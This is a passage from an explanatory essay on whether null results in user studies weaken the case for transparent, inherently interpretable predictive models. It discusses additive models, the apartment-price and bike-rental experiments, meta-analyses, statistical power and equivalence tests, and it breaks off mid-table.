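# What null user-study results mean for the case for inherently interpretable models

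## Transparent models and the benefits claimed for them

Predictive models are formulas that use facts about a case to make a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default or that a released prisoner will be arrested again. Banks, courts and hospitals consult them when making decisions about people. Most such models now come from machine learning, in which an algorithm finds the formula that best fits past cases. Some of these formulas are short enough to write on an index card, but others contain millions of numbers, and not even the people who built them can follow how an applicant's details produce a score.

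An inherently interpretable, or transparent, model is one whose whole calculation a person can read and follow. A black-box model is one whose calculation is too complex to follow, or whose owner keeps it secret. Complexity and secrecy need not go together. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS takes in more than 130 pieces of information and its formula is a trade secret, but its documentation suggests that people could follow the formula if the company published it. Outsiders may also lack query access to a secret model, which is the ability to send it inputs and see its predictions.

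People usually explain a black-box model's output with a post-hoc explanation, which a second method produces after the model has run. SHAP, a widely used method, splits each prediction into one contribution per input, so a bank could tell an applicant roughly how far existing debts had lowered the score. These contributions summarise the model's behaviour but do not show the steps of its calculation. A transparent model needs no second method. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes the explanation of a transparent model as an exact representation of its logic, and a post-hoc explanation as an approximation that may not match how the model reached its decision.

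### How an additive model works

Many of the transparent models in this debate are additive models, also called generalised additive models or GAMs. An additive model computes one separate effect for each input and sums them:

prediction = b0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

Here x1 to xn are the inputs, b0 is a starting value that is the same for everyone, and each f is a function that converts the value of one input into an amount to add or subtract. Because f1 depends only on x1, a reader can plot it as a curve and see everything the model does with that input. A neural network has no such separate parts because it combines all its inputs in one large function. Some additive models also include a few terms for pairs of inputs, which developers display as heat maps. When the outcome is yes or no, a fixed conversion turns the sum into a probability.

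The simplest additive models are points tables, in which each f takes only a few whole-number values. An invented one for credit might look like this:

| Input | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting points (b0) | 10 |
| Length of credit history (f1) | under 2 years: 0; 2 to 7 years: 10; over 7 years: 20 |
| Late payments in the past two years (f2) | two or more: 0; one: 10; none: 25 |
| Share of credit limit in use (f3) | over 70%: 0; 30% to 70%: 10; under 30%: 20 |
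| Time in current job (f4) | under 1 year: 0; 1 year or more: 5 |

Suppose the bank lends to anyone with 50 points or more. An applicant has a five-year credit history, one late payment, 45% of the credit limit in use and three years in the same job. The score is 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 45, and the bank refuses. The applicant can see that a clean payment record would have brought the score to 60, and that cutting card use to below 30% of the limit would bring it to 55. A bank examiner could also spot mistakes in the table before anyone applies, such as a coding error that swapped the values in the late-payments row, so that two or more missed payments earned 25 points and none earned 0.

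Real tables of this sort are about as short. Rudin reproduces one with five rows that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. Three rows about past arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24 add a point each, and the fifth subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A strip underneath converts the total s into a risk, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(1 − s)), so a total of 1 means 50% and a total of 4 means 95.3%. An algorithm chose the rows and points by looking for whole numbers between −10 and 10 that minimise the prediction error plus a fixed penalty for every row, so a row is included only if it reduces the error enough to offset the penalty.

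An additive model is not necessarily transparent. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, sets a strict test in which a person must be able to take the inputs and step through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. A linear formula with thousands of terms fails, and so does a long enough list of rules. Lipton also describes a looser standard, which requires each part of the model to make sense by itself. Billa and colleagues class decision trees under the strict standard and additive models under the looser one. Predicting a model's output in one's head, which researchers call simulation, is easy with five rows of points and nearly impossible with forty curves, though a patient expert could still check the curves one at a time for anything odd.

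### Rudin's argument

Rudin's paper is the standard statement of the case for transparent models in high-stakes decisions, such as those about bail, credit and medical treatment. Much of it argues against deploying a black-box model and attaching a post-hoc explanation.

Critics of post-hoc explanations argue that an explanation that matched the black-box model perfectly would itself be a transparent model that did the same job, so nobody would need the black box. A post-hoc explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the reader cannot tell where. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases misdescribes one case in ten. Even an explanation that matched every prediction could use different inputs from the model. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and accused COMPAS of depending on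 race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a formula that uses race can approximate a model that does not use it.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) measured how unfaithful explanations are in practice. They added up the effects that each of four explanation methods assigned to the inputs and checked how well the sum reproduced the black-box model's predictions on new cases. Across 13 real datasets, the best method, SHAP, recovered about four fifths of the variation in those predictions, which leaves a real gap, as Rudin would expect. Selbæk and Hammer nonetheless think their results lean against Rudin, because the explanations carried nearly as much information about the outcome as an additive model did, and the black-box models were slightly more accurate than either. They add that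 the dispute depends on matters such as auditing and the ability to contest a decision, which no fidelity score can measure.

Rudin also claims that giving up the black box usually sacrifices little or no accuracy when the data are tabular, with columns that each mean something, like age or income. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, give this some support. Across 143 papers, they found that neither kind of model consistently outperformed the other. Rudin also offers a reason to expect little loss. Many different formulas usually fit a finite dataset about equally well, and the more there are, the likelier it is that a person can read at least one of them. Rudin presents this as a conjecture about why readable and accurate models keep turning up, and it does not guarantee one for any particular problem.

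The evidence is thinner for the remaining claim, that faults are easier to find in a transparent model. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding and fixing problems in the data, and fitting again. This is first-hand testimony, but Rudin describes no parallel team that tried the same thing with black-box models. Another of Rudin's examples is a neural network for reading chest X-rays that relied on the word "portable" printed on some of the images. The researchers discovered this even though their model was a black box, and Rudin concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have exposed it too. The example therefore supports inspecting models more strongly than it supports requiring them to be transparent.

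Typing errors are a similar case. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error, against about 5% of forms with five entries. This is a strong argument for short models. A short model would have the same low error rate if its owner kept it secret, though the person it scored would find it harder to spot the remaining errors.

Rudin proposes a rule on this basis: for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black-box model when a transparent one performs equally well.

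### User benefits and institutional benefits

Rudin also argues that transparent models help the people who use them. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current charge is, so judges are supposed to weigh that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. With a transparent model, they could see that the seriousness of the charge was missing and adjust for it. This is a claim about how users will behave, so testing it requires different evidence from testing the claim about finding faults.

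*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) lists the purposes for which people want to understand a model, including debugging it, checking that it complies with regulations, deciding what to do with its output and contesting a decision, and places each purpose at a stage in the model's life. The benefits that advocates claim for transparency fall into two groups when sorted by stage. User benefits go to someone who has a prediction and must make a decision. Institutional benefits arise before the model goes into use or after a decision has been made, and do not depend on the user reading anything.

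| Benefit | Who gains | When | What would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *User:* simulating the model | The person using the prediction | During each case | Closer guesses at what the model will predict |
| *User:* following it when it is right | The user, and the person the decision concerns | During each case | Final decisions closer to the model's where the model is more accurate than the user |
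| *User:* correcting it when it is wrong | The user, and the person the decision concerns | During each case | Final decisions further from the model's where the model errs |
| *Institutional:* auditing | The organisation or regulator, and everyone the model will score | Before use, and at intervals afterwards | Auditors find more of the faults, or find them sooner |
| *Institutional:* validation before use | The organisation deciding whether to adopt the model, and everyone it will score | Before use, and after each update | Reviewers repair or reject more of the bad models, and fewer fail in service |
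| *Institutional:* accountability | People whom a decision has harmed, and the courts and regulators that hear them | After the decision | More of the wrong decisions come to light, and more people get them reversed |

An auditor here is a person or program that examines a whole model for faults rather than using it case by case. Validation is the decision, informed by this examination, about whether the model is fit for the job.

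Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) are largely responsible for the clear definitions of the user benefits. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, they argue that interpretability should be judged by how people behave with a model, not by what appeals to the modeller's intuition. They measure simulation as the distance between a person's guess at the model's prediction and the prediction itself. For both following and correcting, they measure the distance between the model's prediction and the person's final estimate. A small distance is good on ordinary cases, where the model beats most people, and a large one is good on cases the model gets badly wrong. Someone who trusts every prediction will do well on the ordinary cases and badly on the errors, so transparency helps fully only if it lets people tell the two apart. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021)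 adopt much the same standard in *Interpretable Machine Learning* when they write that transparent models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". Simulation is worth little unless it leads to following or correcting, and when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with a model's help, only simulation clearly improved.

Nobody has specified the institutional benefits as precisely, although institutions seem to be the most interested in them. The interviews in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) suggest that engineers and data scientists are the main users of explanations of individual predictions, that they use them to audit models before release, and that organisations seldom show them to end users. The interviews cover explanation techniques in general, so they indicate who wants to look inside models but don't establish whether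 doing so works better when the model is transparent.

Institutional benefits also differ in that they may need only one reading by one competent person, while a user benefit has to recur in case after case, with whatever attention a tired loan officer can spare. If an examiner catches the swapped late-payments row before launch, every later applicant is better off, including those who never learn that the table exists.

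Most experiments so far have looked for benefits to users, and many have produced null results. Researchers typically give some participants a transparent model and others a black-box model, then compare how well the two groups do. A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large, and a null result is a failure to find a significant difference. A null result doesn't prove that the difference is zero, because a small or noisy study can easily miss a real effect. It also doesn't show harm, which would require the group with the transparent model to do significantly worse.

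If user benefits fail to appear, that counts directly against Rudin's hope that transparent models will help the judges who use them. It does not affect the claim that post-hoc explanations are unfaithful, which concerns how two formulas relate rather than how people behave. The claim that transparency helps people find faults is mostly about experts, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited laypeople. Even a modest institutional benefit could justify choosing a transparent model that predicts as well as the black box, but if it predicts worse, its advocates have to show that the benefit outweighs the extra mistakes.

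## What the user studies measured and found

### The apartment-price experiments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested all three user benefits on one task, estimating the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 laypeople recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They pre-registered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data so that they could not pick out a flattering comparison afterwards.

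Participants saw eight facts about each apartment, including its size, its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, its maintenance fee and its distance from the subway. Most of them also got a price prediction from a model. The researchers varied two things about this model, how many inputs it used and whether people could see its formula. In experiment 1 the groups were:

| | Two inputs | Eight inputs |
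|---|---|---|
| Formula visible | 248 people | 247 people |
| Formula hidden | 247 people | 256 people |

A fifth group of 252 people had no model.

Both models were linear formulas, the simplest kind of additive model. The two-input version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed amount. The models were almost equally accurate, and the researchers picked ordinary apartments for which the two predictions matched when rounded to the nearest $100,000. All four groups therefore received the same advice about the same apartments, so any difference in how they used it must come from the presentation.

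Rudin's rule covers this situation, where the transparent model predicts as well as the black box. But the black box here was a simple formula that the researchers kept hidden, so they tested the effect of seeing a formula rather than of replacing a complicated model with a simple one.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The study measured how close these estimates came to the model's predictions. On the first ten new apartments, this showed how far participants followed the model. The last two had odd layouts and the model overpriced them, so there it showed how far participants corrected the model's errors.

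The group with the visible two-input formula simulated the model much better than the other groups (t(994) = −12.06, where the minus sign means smaller errors). A t statistic is the difference between groups divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and in samples of this size a value beyond about 2 in either direction is significant. But this group's own estimates were not significantly closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the hidden eight-input formula (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The p value means that if presentation made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large half the time.

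This comparison should have favoured transparency, since it set the simplest visible model, with two inputs, against the longest hidden one, with eight. People with a model priced ordinary apartments better than people without one but worse than the model alone, so on average they would have done better by moving closer to its predictions. Participants reported more confidence in the visible model than in the hidden one, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but they did not rely on it more.

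For experiment 2, the researchers divided all the prices by ten, in case Manhattan prices had confused people from elsewhere in the country, and recruited 750 new participants. The advantage in simulation replicated (t(594) = −10.41), but the difference in confidence did not. There was again no significant difference in following (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.63).

In both experiments, the people who saw the eight-input formula simulated the model least well, strayed furthest from its predictions and priced apartments least accurately. The researchers did not preregister this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. Still, a formula of eight multiplications and a sum would pass even Lipton's strict test of transparency, and showing it seems to have hindered people.

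Distance from the prediction is a crude measure of following, because people can end up near the model simply by having agreed with it from the start. In experiment 3, with 1,000 participants, the researchers also measured weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Suppose someone first guesses $1.0 million, learns that the model predicts $1.4 million, and settles on $1.1 million. This person has moved $0.1 million out of a possible $0.4 million, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the model, and 1 means adopting its prediction. The visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one did not differ significantly on this measure either (p = 0.205). Telling another group that the hidden model's predictions came from a human expert also made no difference.

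In a pilot for this experiment, people made a first estimate for each apartment after seeing the model at work on earlier ones. Those shown the two-input formula came closer to the model's predictions before seeing them, apparently because they had learned what a bathroom was worth. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues call this a potential benefit of simple transparent models, but it would have distorted the weight of advice, so in the final version they collected every first estimate before mentioning the model. That version could not test whether people learn about the task itself from a readable model, so the null result in experiment 3 doesn't count against that idea.

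In some of the experiments, seeing the model's formula made people significantly worse at correcting its mistakes, rather than having no effect. In experiments 1 and 2, people who could see the formula moved less from the model's inflated price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms than people who could not. This difference did not appear in experiment 3. In experiment 4, which had 800 participants, it appeared only when the screen carried no warning that the apartment was unusual.

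### The bike-rental experiment

A linear formula is a very simple transparent model. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) instead used an additive model with curves, of the kind that advocates usually recommend. The study examined algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to rely on a model even when it predicts better than they do. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) had reduced this reluctance in an experiment by letting people adjust the model's predictions slightly. Bohlen and colleagues tested whether showing people how the model works would also reduce it, or even make the adjustments unnecessary.

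The researchers recruited 300 people online, dropped 20 who failed attention checks, and asked the remaining 280 to predict how many bikes a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour. The inputs were temperature, humidity, wind speed, weather, time of day and type of day. Everyone was told that demand averaged 190 bikes an hour and that the model's predictions were off by 80 on average. About half also saw a plot of each input's effect. More accurate predictions earned a larger bonus, up to £5.

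The researchers also varied how much control people had. One group had to use the model's predictions unchanged or do without them. A second group had the same choice, but those who accepted the model could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes. People in these two groups chose once, before making 20 predictions, and those who declined the model never saw its output. A third group wasn't asked to choose. They saw every model prediction and could change it as they liked.

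Of the 180 people who had the choice, 63.9% of those who had seen the plots chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that was far from significant (p = 0.72). People chose the model much more often when they could adjust its predictions (73.9%) than when they could not (51.1%; p = 0.003).

Accuracy showed a similar pattern across all 280 participants:

| | Average error with plots | Average error without plots |
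|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 bikes | 137.0 bikes |
| Changes of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any change allowed | 96.6 | 102.7 |
| All participants | 108.8 | 115.9 |

Control had a significant effect, but the plots did not (p = 0.09). People with the plots still had lower errors in every row, so this null result is less clear than the one in the apartment experiments, where there was hardly any difference in how closely people followed the model's predictions.

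It is also hard to tell from the error figures how closely people followed the model. In the first two groups, a person's error depended heavily on the single choice at the start. Someone who accepted the model and could not make changes received its errors, and someone who declined it had to predict without it. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that people who had seen the plots may have learned how weather and time of day affect demand, which would have helped them even without the model's predictions. Much the same happened in the apartment pilot. The third row is the best guide to how people use predictions in front of them. The gap there was about six bikes, and the group's average error was still well above the model's 80.

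Participants saw the plots before they started predicting, and the researchers did not check whether anyone had studied them. A loan officer who works with the same points table every day would have far more chance to learn it. The experiment also had no equivalent of the three-bathroom apartment, so it did not separately measure whether the plots helped people correct the model's large errors.

### What the pooled studies add

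Far more people have taken part in experiments on explanations in general. Researchers have combined the results in meta-analyses, which average many studies and give more weight to the more precise ones. Most of the explanations tested were post-hoc, so the results are only indirect evidence about transparent models.

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) ran a typical experiment of this kind with 300 laypeople. Participants read short descriptions of individuals and judged either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. A third saw only the description, a third also saw a black-box model's prediction, and a third saw the description, the prediction and a rule that a second method had extracted to explain it. On the income task, the predictions helped, but adding the rule did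 not help significantly more (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither made a significant difference. Participants followed correct predictions more often than incorrect ones, which shows some ability to tell them apart, but the rules did not significantly improve that ability.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 such studies of yes-or-no decisions from 27 articles (XAI stands for explainable AI). Haag reported results as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. People given predictions with explanations did better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but most of that gain came from the predictions. Across 7,706 participants, adding explanations to the predictions improved performance by only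 0.09. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, where individual accuracy had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, an effect of that size would raise accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

Even this small effect is doubtful. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as poorly documented random assignment or participants excluded after the fact. The studies with the highest risk reported the largest benefits. Without them, the pooled effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Among the studies with the lowest risk, it was 0.05.

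Haag left out simulation tasks, in which people guess what a model will predict, so the figures exclude the one benefit that clearly appeared in the apartment experiments. Haag also included only yes-or-no decisions, which leaves out estimates such as prices and rental counts. One study in the pool, by Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), gave people explanations from an additive model and asked them to judge whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise its price. According to Haag's summary, people did not do significantly better with these explanations or with SHAP than with no help, but they did with LIME, another post-hoc method. Haag leaves the comparison between post-hoc explanations and interpretable models to future work, so the pooled estimate can't show whether interpretable models do better.

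Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked more broadly whether people working with AI do better than either would alone. They pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, the combinations beat people working alone (g = 0.64) but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Adding a person lowered performance when the AI was the stronger of the two, but the combination beat both when the person was stronger.

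Vaccaro and colleagues cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time on two tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, the apartment and bike experiments were a difficult setting for any explanation to help, because in both the model generally predicted better than the participants.

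Explanations made no significant difference to any of this. In the supplement to the preprint of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, the average effect of combining humans and AI, relative to the better of the two alone, is −0.25 for the 142 effect sizes with explanations and −0.21 for the 228 without. This is weaker evidence than Haag's on the value of explanations, because it compares different experiments, whereas Haag compared groups within the same experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues also recorded only whether an explanation was present, not what kind it was.

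*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same 74 papers, noting which experiments told participants the right answer after each case. Only ten papers included such feedback. The average effect of explanations was 0.30 with feedback, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero, and −0.31 without it. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help only when people can learn from experience how far to trust the AI. This is plausible, but no study in the set varied the feedback itself, so something else about those experiments could be responsible. Alufaisan and colleagues told people after every decision whether they had been right, but this was not enough to make explanations help. In the first apartment experiment, people practiced on ten apartments and were shown the true prices, but this did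 not make them follow the visible formula more closely.

The newest and largest collection is less directly relevant. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. They excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, so a points table for credit or bail would not have qualified. Gains over people working alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The researchers treat this as a lead for future experiments, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways.

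### Professionals as participants

The people in the apartment and bike experiments were members of the public, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that data scientists or domain experts might have behaved differently. The meta-analyses include some professionals. Doctors took part in several of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, and the type of participant made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Haag's meta-analysis includes work by Gombolay and colleagues (2024), who gave neurology diagnosis tasks to the general public in one study and to a medical group in another. In that work, explanations did not consistently improve accuracy, and more experience seemed to go with worse decisions. Neither finding isolates the effect of a transparent model, so they are weak evidence about what a judge or loan officer would gain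 from one.

In Rudin's example, a judge knows how serious the current charge is, sees that the model ignores it, and adjusts. Participants had little to gain from a similar adjustment when pricing the ordinary apartments. Those with the visible two-input formula could see that it ignored the maintenance fee and the subway, but the eight-input model used both and was hardly more accurate. The three-bathroom apartment was closer to the judge's situation. Participants knew that it had only one bedroom, and those with the visible two-input formula could see that it ignored bedrooms. They still corrected the model less than people who could not see the formula, at least when nothing on the screen drew their attention to the layout. Judges have years of practice in noticing what is unusual about a case and may not need such a prompt, but an experiment with judges would have to show that.

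### Which benefits the studies tested

The table sets each study against the benefits that advocates claim.

| Study | Participants | Task | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, experiment 1 | 1,250 laypeople | Pricing apartments with a linear model | Simulation; following; correcting | Better; null; worse on one of two odd apartments |
| Experiment 2 | 750 laypeople | The same, with prices divided by ten | Simulation; following; correcting | Better; null; worse on one of two odd apartments |
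| Experiment 3 | 1,000 laypeople | The same, with first estimates before seeing the model | Following; correcting | Null; null |
| Experiment 4 | 800 laypeople | Pricing odd apartments, with or without a warning | Correcting | Worse without a warning; null with one |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 280 laypeople | Predicting bike rentals with an additive model | Choosing the model; accuracy | Null; null |
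| Alufaisan and colleagues | 300 laypeople | Judging reoffending or income, with post-hoc explanations | Accuracy; telling right predictions from wrong ones | Null; null |
| Haag | 7,706 people, pooled | Yes-or-no decisions, mostly with post-hoc explanations | Accuracy compared with predictions alone | g = 0.09; null without the riskiest studies |
| Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) | 106 experiments, pooled | Mostly decisions, with any kind of explanation | Performance compared with people alone, and with the better of human and AI | Null for explanations |
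| Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) | 420 papers, pooled | Work with generative AI | Performance compared with people alone | Larger gains with explanations, as a correlation |
| None of the above | – | Examining a whole model for faults | Auditing | Not tested |
| None of the above | – | Deciding whether a model is fit for use | Validation | Not tested |
| None of the above | – | Exposing and reversing wrong decisions | Accountability | Not tested |

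## What a null result can show

Neither the apartment experiment nor the bike-rental experiment found that people made significantly better decisions when they could see how a model worked. But one study was much more likely than the other to detect a benefit if there was one, so its null result is stronger evidence against transparency.

### Power, intervals and equivalence

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Power is higher in larger studies and for larger effects, and lower when people vary widely. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which means missing a real effect of that size one time in five.

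In the bike-rental study, the average error was about 7.1 bikes lower with the plots than without them. How far this might be from the true effect depends on the standard error, which measures how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people. It follows from the spread of individual errors in each group (standard deviations of 42.4 and 53.9) and the group sizes (141 and 139):

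standard error = √(42.4²/141 + 53.9²/139) ≈ 5.8 bikes

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of studies. Here the interval runs from roughly 18.6 fewer bikes of error to 4.3 more. The result is null because the interval includes zero, but it also includes a reduction of 18 bikes, which would cut the error by about 16%. Letting people adjust the predictions by up to 50 bikes, rather than not at all, lowered the average error by 18.8, and Bohlen and colleagues treat that as a clear success. Their data cannot rule out that the plots help almost as much.

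The simple comparison is also slightly biased against the plots. By chance, more of the people without plots were in the group that could change predictions freely (56 against 44), and that group had the lowest errors. Comparing only people who had the same degree of control, and then averaging, gives a reduction in error of about 9.6 bikes, with an interval from 20.8 fewer to 1.5 more.

If the true reduction is about 7 bikes, a study of this size would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would need 1,289 participants in their main analysis, or about 2,000 in a simple comparison of two groups, to have a 95% chance of detecting such a small effect. For the usual 80% chance, a simple comparison would need about 1,400 participants, five times as many as they had.

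The first apartment experiment was much more sensitive. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to choose a sample size that would give them 80% power to detect a $50,000 difference in how far people strayed from the model's predictions. That is about 4% of the average prediction for the ordinary apartments, which was about $1.2 million. Detecting it with 80% power requires a standard error of about $18,000. People with the visible two-input formula strayed about $12,000 *further* from the predictions than people with the hidden eight-input one. If the data were as noisy as the pilot suggested, the interval around that difference runs from $23,000 closer to $47,000 further, so a benefit of $50,000 closer is well outside it.

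Researchers who want to show that an effect is negligible can run an equivalence test. They name the smallest effect that would matter, called the margin, and check whether the data rule out effects that large. A common version requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the margin on both sides of zero. For the bike study, that interval runs from 16.7 fewer bikes to 2.4 more, so the study fails the test with a margin of 10 bikes. It has shown neither that the plots help nor that their effect is negligible. The apartment experiment passes with a margin of $50,000, assuming the noise that the pilot suggested.

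The choice of margin depends on the drawbacks of using a transparent model. If the model predicts as well as the black box and has no other drawbacks, even a tiny benefit matters, and no affordable study could rule one out. If it predicts worse, the margin is the benefit needed to offset the extra mistakes, and a study can realistically test for a benefit of that size.

### How far a null should move a belief

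Bayes' rule turns power into a statement about belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a probability b that transparency has an effect of the size the study was designed to find, and that otherwise it has none. A study with a 5% false-positive rate returns a null 95% of the time when there is no effect, and returns one with probability 1 − power when there is. After a null, the belief should be:

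b × (1 − power) / [b × (1 − power) + (1 − b) × 0.95]

For someone who starts at 50%, this gives:

| Power of each study | Belief after one null | Belief after two independent nulls |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 4% |
| 20% | 46% | 41% |

The null from the low-powered study should barely change the belief, because the study would probably have produced a null whether or not the effect exists. It would take nine such nulls to change the belief as much as one null from a study with 80% power. This is one reason meta-analysts pool estimated effects instead of counting how many studies reached significance.

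The calculation uses only the fact that the result was null, not its size or direction. Using the estimates themselves widens the gap between the two experiments. Suppose someone is undecided between a true reduction of 10 bikes and no effect. The observed reduction of 7.1 is about 1.9 times as likely if the plots help by 10 bikes, so their belief that the plots help should rise from 50% to about 65%. In the apartment experiment, the estimate was in the wrong direction. On the pilot's assumption about noise, it was over 300 times less likely given a $50,000 benefit than given none, so a 50% belief in that benefit should fall below 1%. So although both results are null, the bike study is weak evidence for a modest benefit and the apartment experiment is strong evidence against a larger one.

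None of this yet concerns auditors, whom neither study tested. A null about users can change a belief about auditors only if the two claims are connected, in the sense that auditors are more likely to benefit if users do. If the study bears on auditors in no other way, then:

change in belief about auditors = change in belief about users × link

where the link is the probability that auditors benefit if users do, minus the probability that they benefit if users do not.

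Suppose someone puts these probabilities at 80% and 60%, so the link is 0.2. A null result from a study with 80% power that lowers their belief about users from 50% to 17% then lowers their belief about auditors from 70% to about 63%. Someone who thinks the two are closely linked, with probabilities of 90% and 10%, should lower their belief about auditors from 50% to about 24% after the same result. Much of the disagreement over what the user studies count against is about the size of this link.

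There is reason to think it is well above zero, since users and auditors read the same coefficients and curves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who could see the formula overlooked the three-bathroom apartment's odd layout because the extra detail overwhelmed them. An auditor has to notice oddities among far more details, and forty curves might distract an expert if eight coefficients are enough to distract people.

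On the other hand, the participants were using the formula to help them price apartments, not auditing it. Nobody asked them whether it made sense to add $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, as an auditor would ask. The task closest to an auditor's was simulation, since a person who wants to know how a model treats applicants with two late payments has to work out what it predicts for them. Transparency also helped most with simulation, though only with the two-input formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues note that what works best for a regulator investigating a refused loan may not suit a data scientist debugging a model or a manager using one. The link between these results and auditing is probably positive but modest, and weaker for the null result on following predictions than for the finding that people struggled with eight inputs.

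### How much an explanation could have helped

A large sample does not help if the task has no room for an explanation to improve people's decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose measuring how much room there is before interpreting a result. They compare people with an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the facts of a case relate to the possible outcomes and always picks the best action.

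Consider an invented lender who must accept or refuse applicants, half of whom would default. An ideal reasoner who knew only that proportion would be right 50% of the time, and one who also saw each applicant's details would be right 80% of the time. Loan officers who see the details and a model's prediction are right 70% of the time, and adding an explanation raises this to 72%. Guo and colleagues would describe the case with three quantities:

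| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | An ideal reasoner with the facts of each case, and one without them | 80 − 50 = 30 points |
| Human-complementary value | An ideal reasoner with the facts, and one who sees only what people decided without the explanation | 80 − 70 = 10 points |
| Behavioural value | People with the explanation, and people without it | 72 − 70 = 2 points |

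User studies measure behavioural value. A gain of two points is a fifth of the 10 points that were available, though it looks negligible beside the officers' 70% accuracy. If the officers had already been right 79% of the time, no explanation could have added more than one point, and even a very large study would probably have produced a null result.

Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation. They define an explanation as something computed from the inputs and the prediction, so it adds no information about the outcome. By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has all the model's inputs does not need the prediction either. Any benefit from an explanation must therefore come from human limitations. People may miss useful information in an applicant's details, and an explanation can make it easier to find.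 They may also understand the case but choose badly, and an explanation can help them judge whether the prediction is likely to be right. Someone who knows nothing about how the details relate to default has no basis for judging either the prediction or the explanation, and would need to be told how likely the prediction is to be correct.

The proof is about decisions on single cases, where the reasoner is uncertain about the applicant, whereas an auditor is uncertain about the model. If someone swapped two values in the late-payments row of the points table, an auditor could see this from the full table but not from one applicant's details and score. A readable formula can therefore inform even an ideal auditor, at least one who could not work out the formula by other means.

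To see whether room for improvement explains real results, Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments with text. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative. The reanalysis gives the change in accuracy when people also had an explanation:

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
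|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reviews | Highlighting of words that mattered to the model | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 (4 to 11) |
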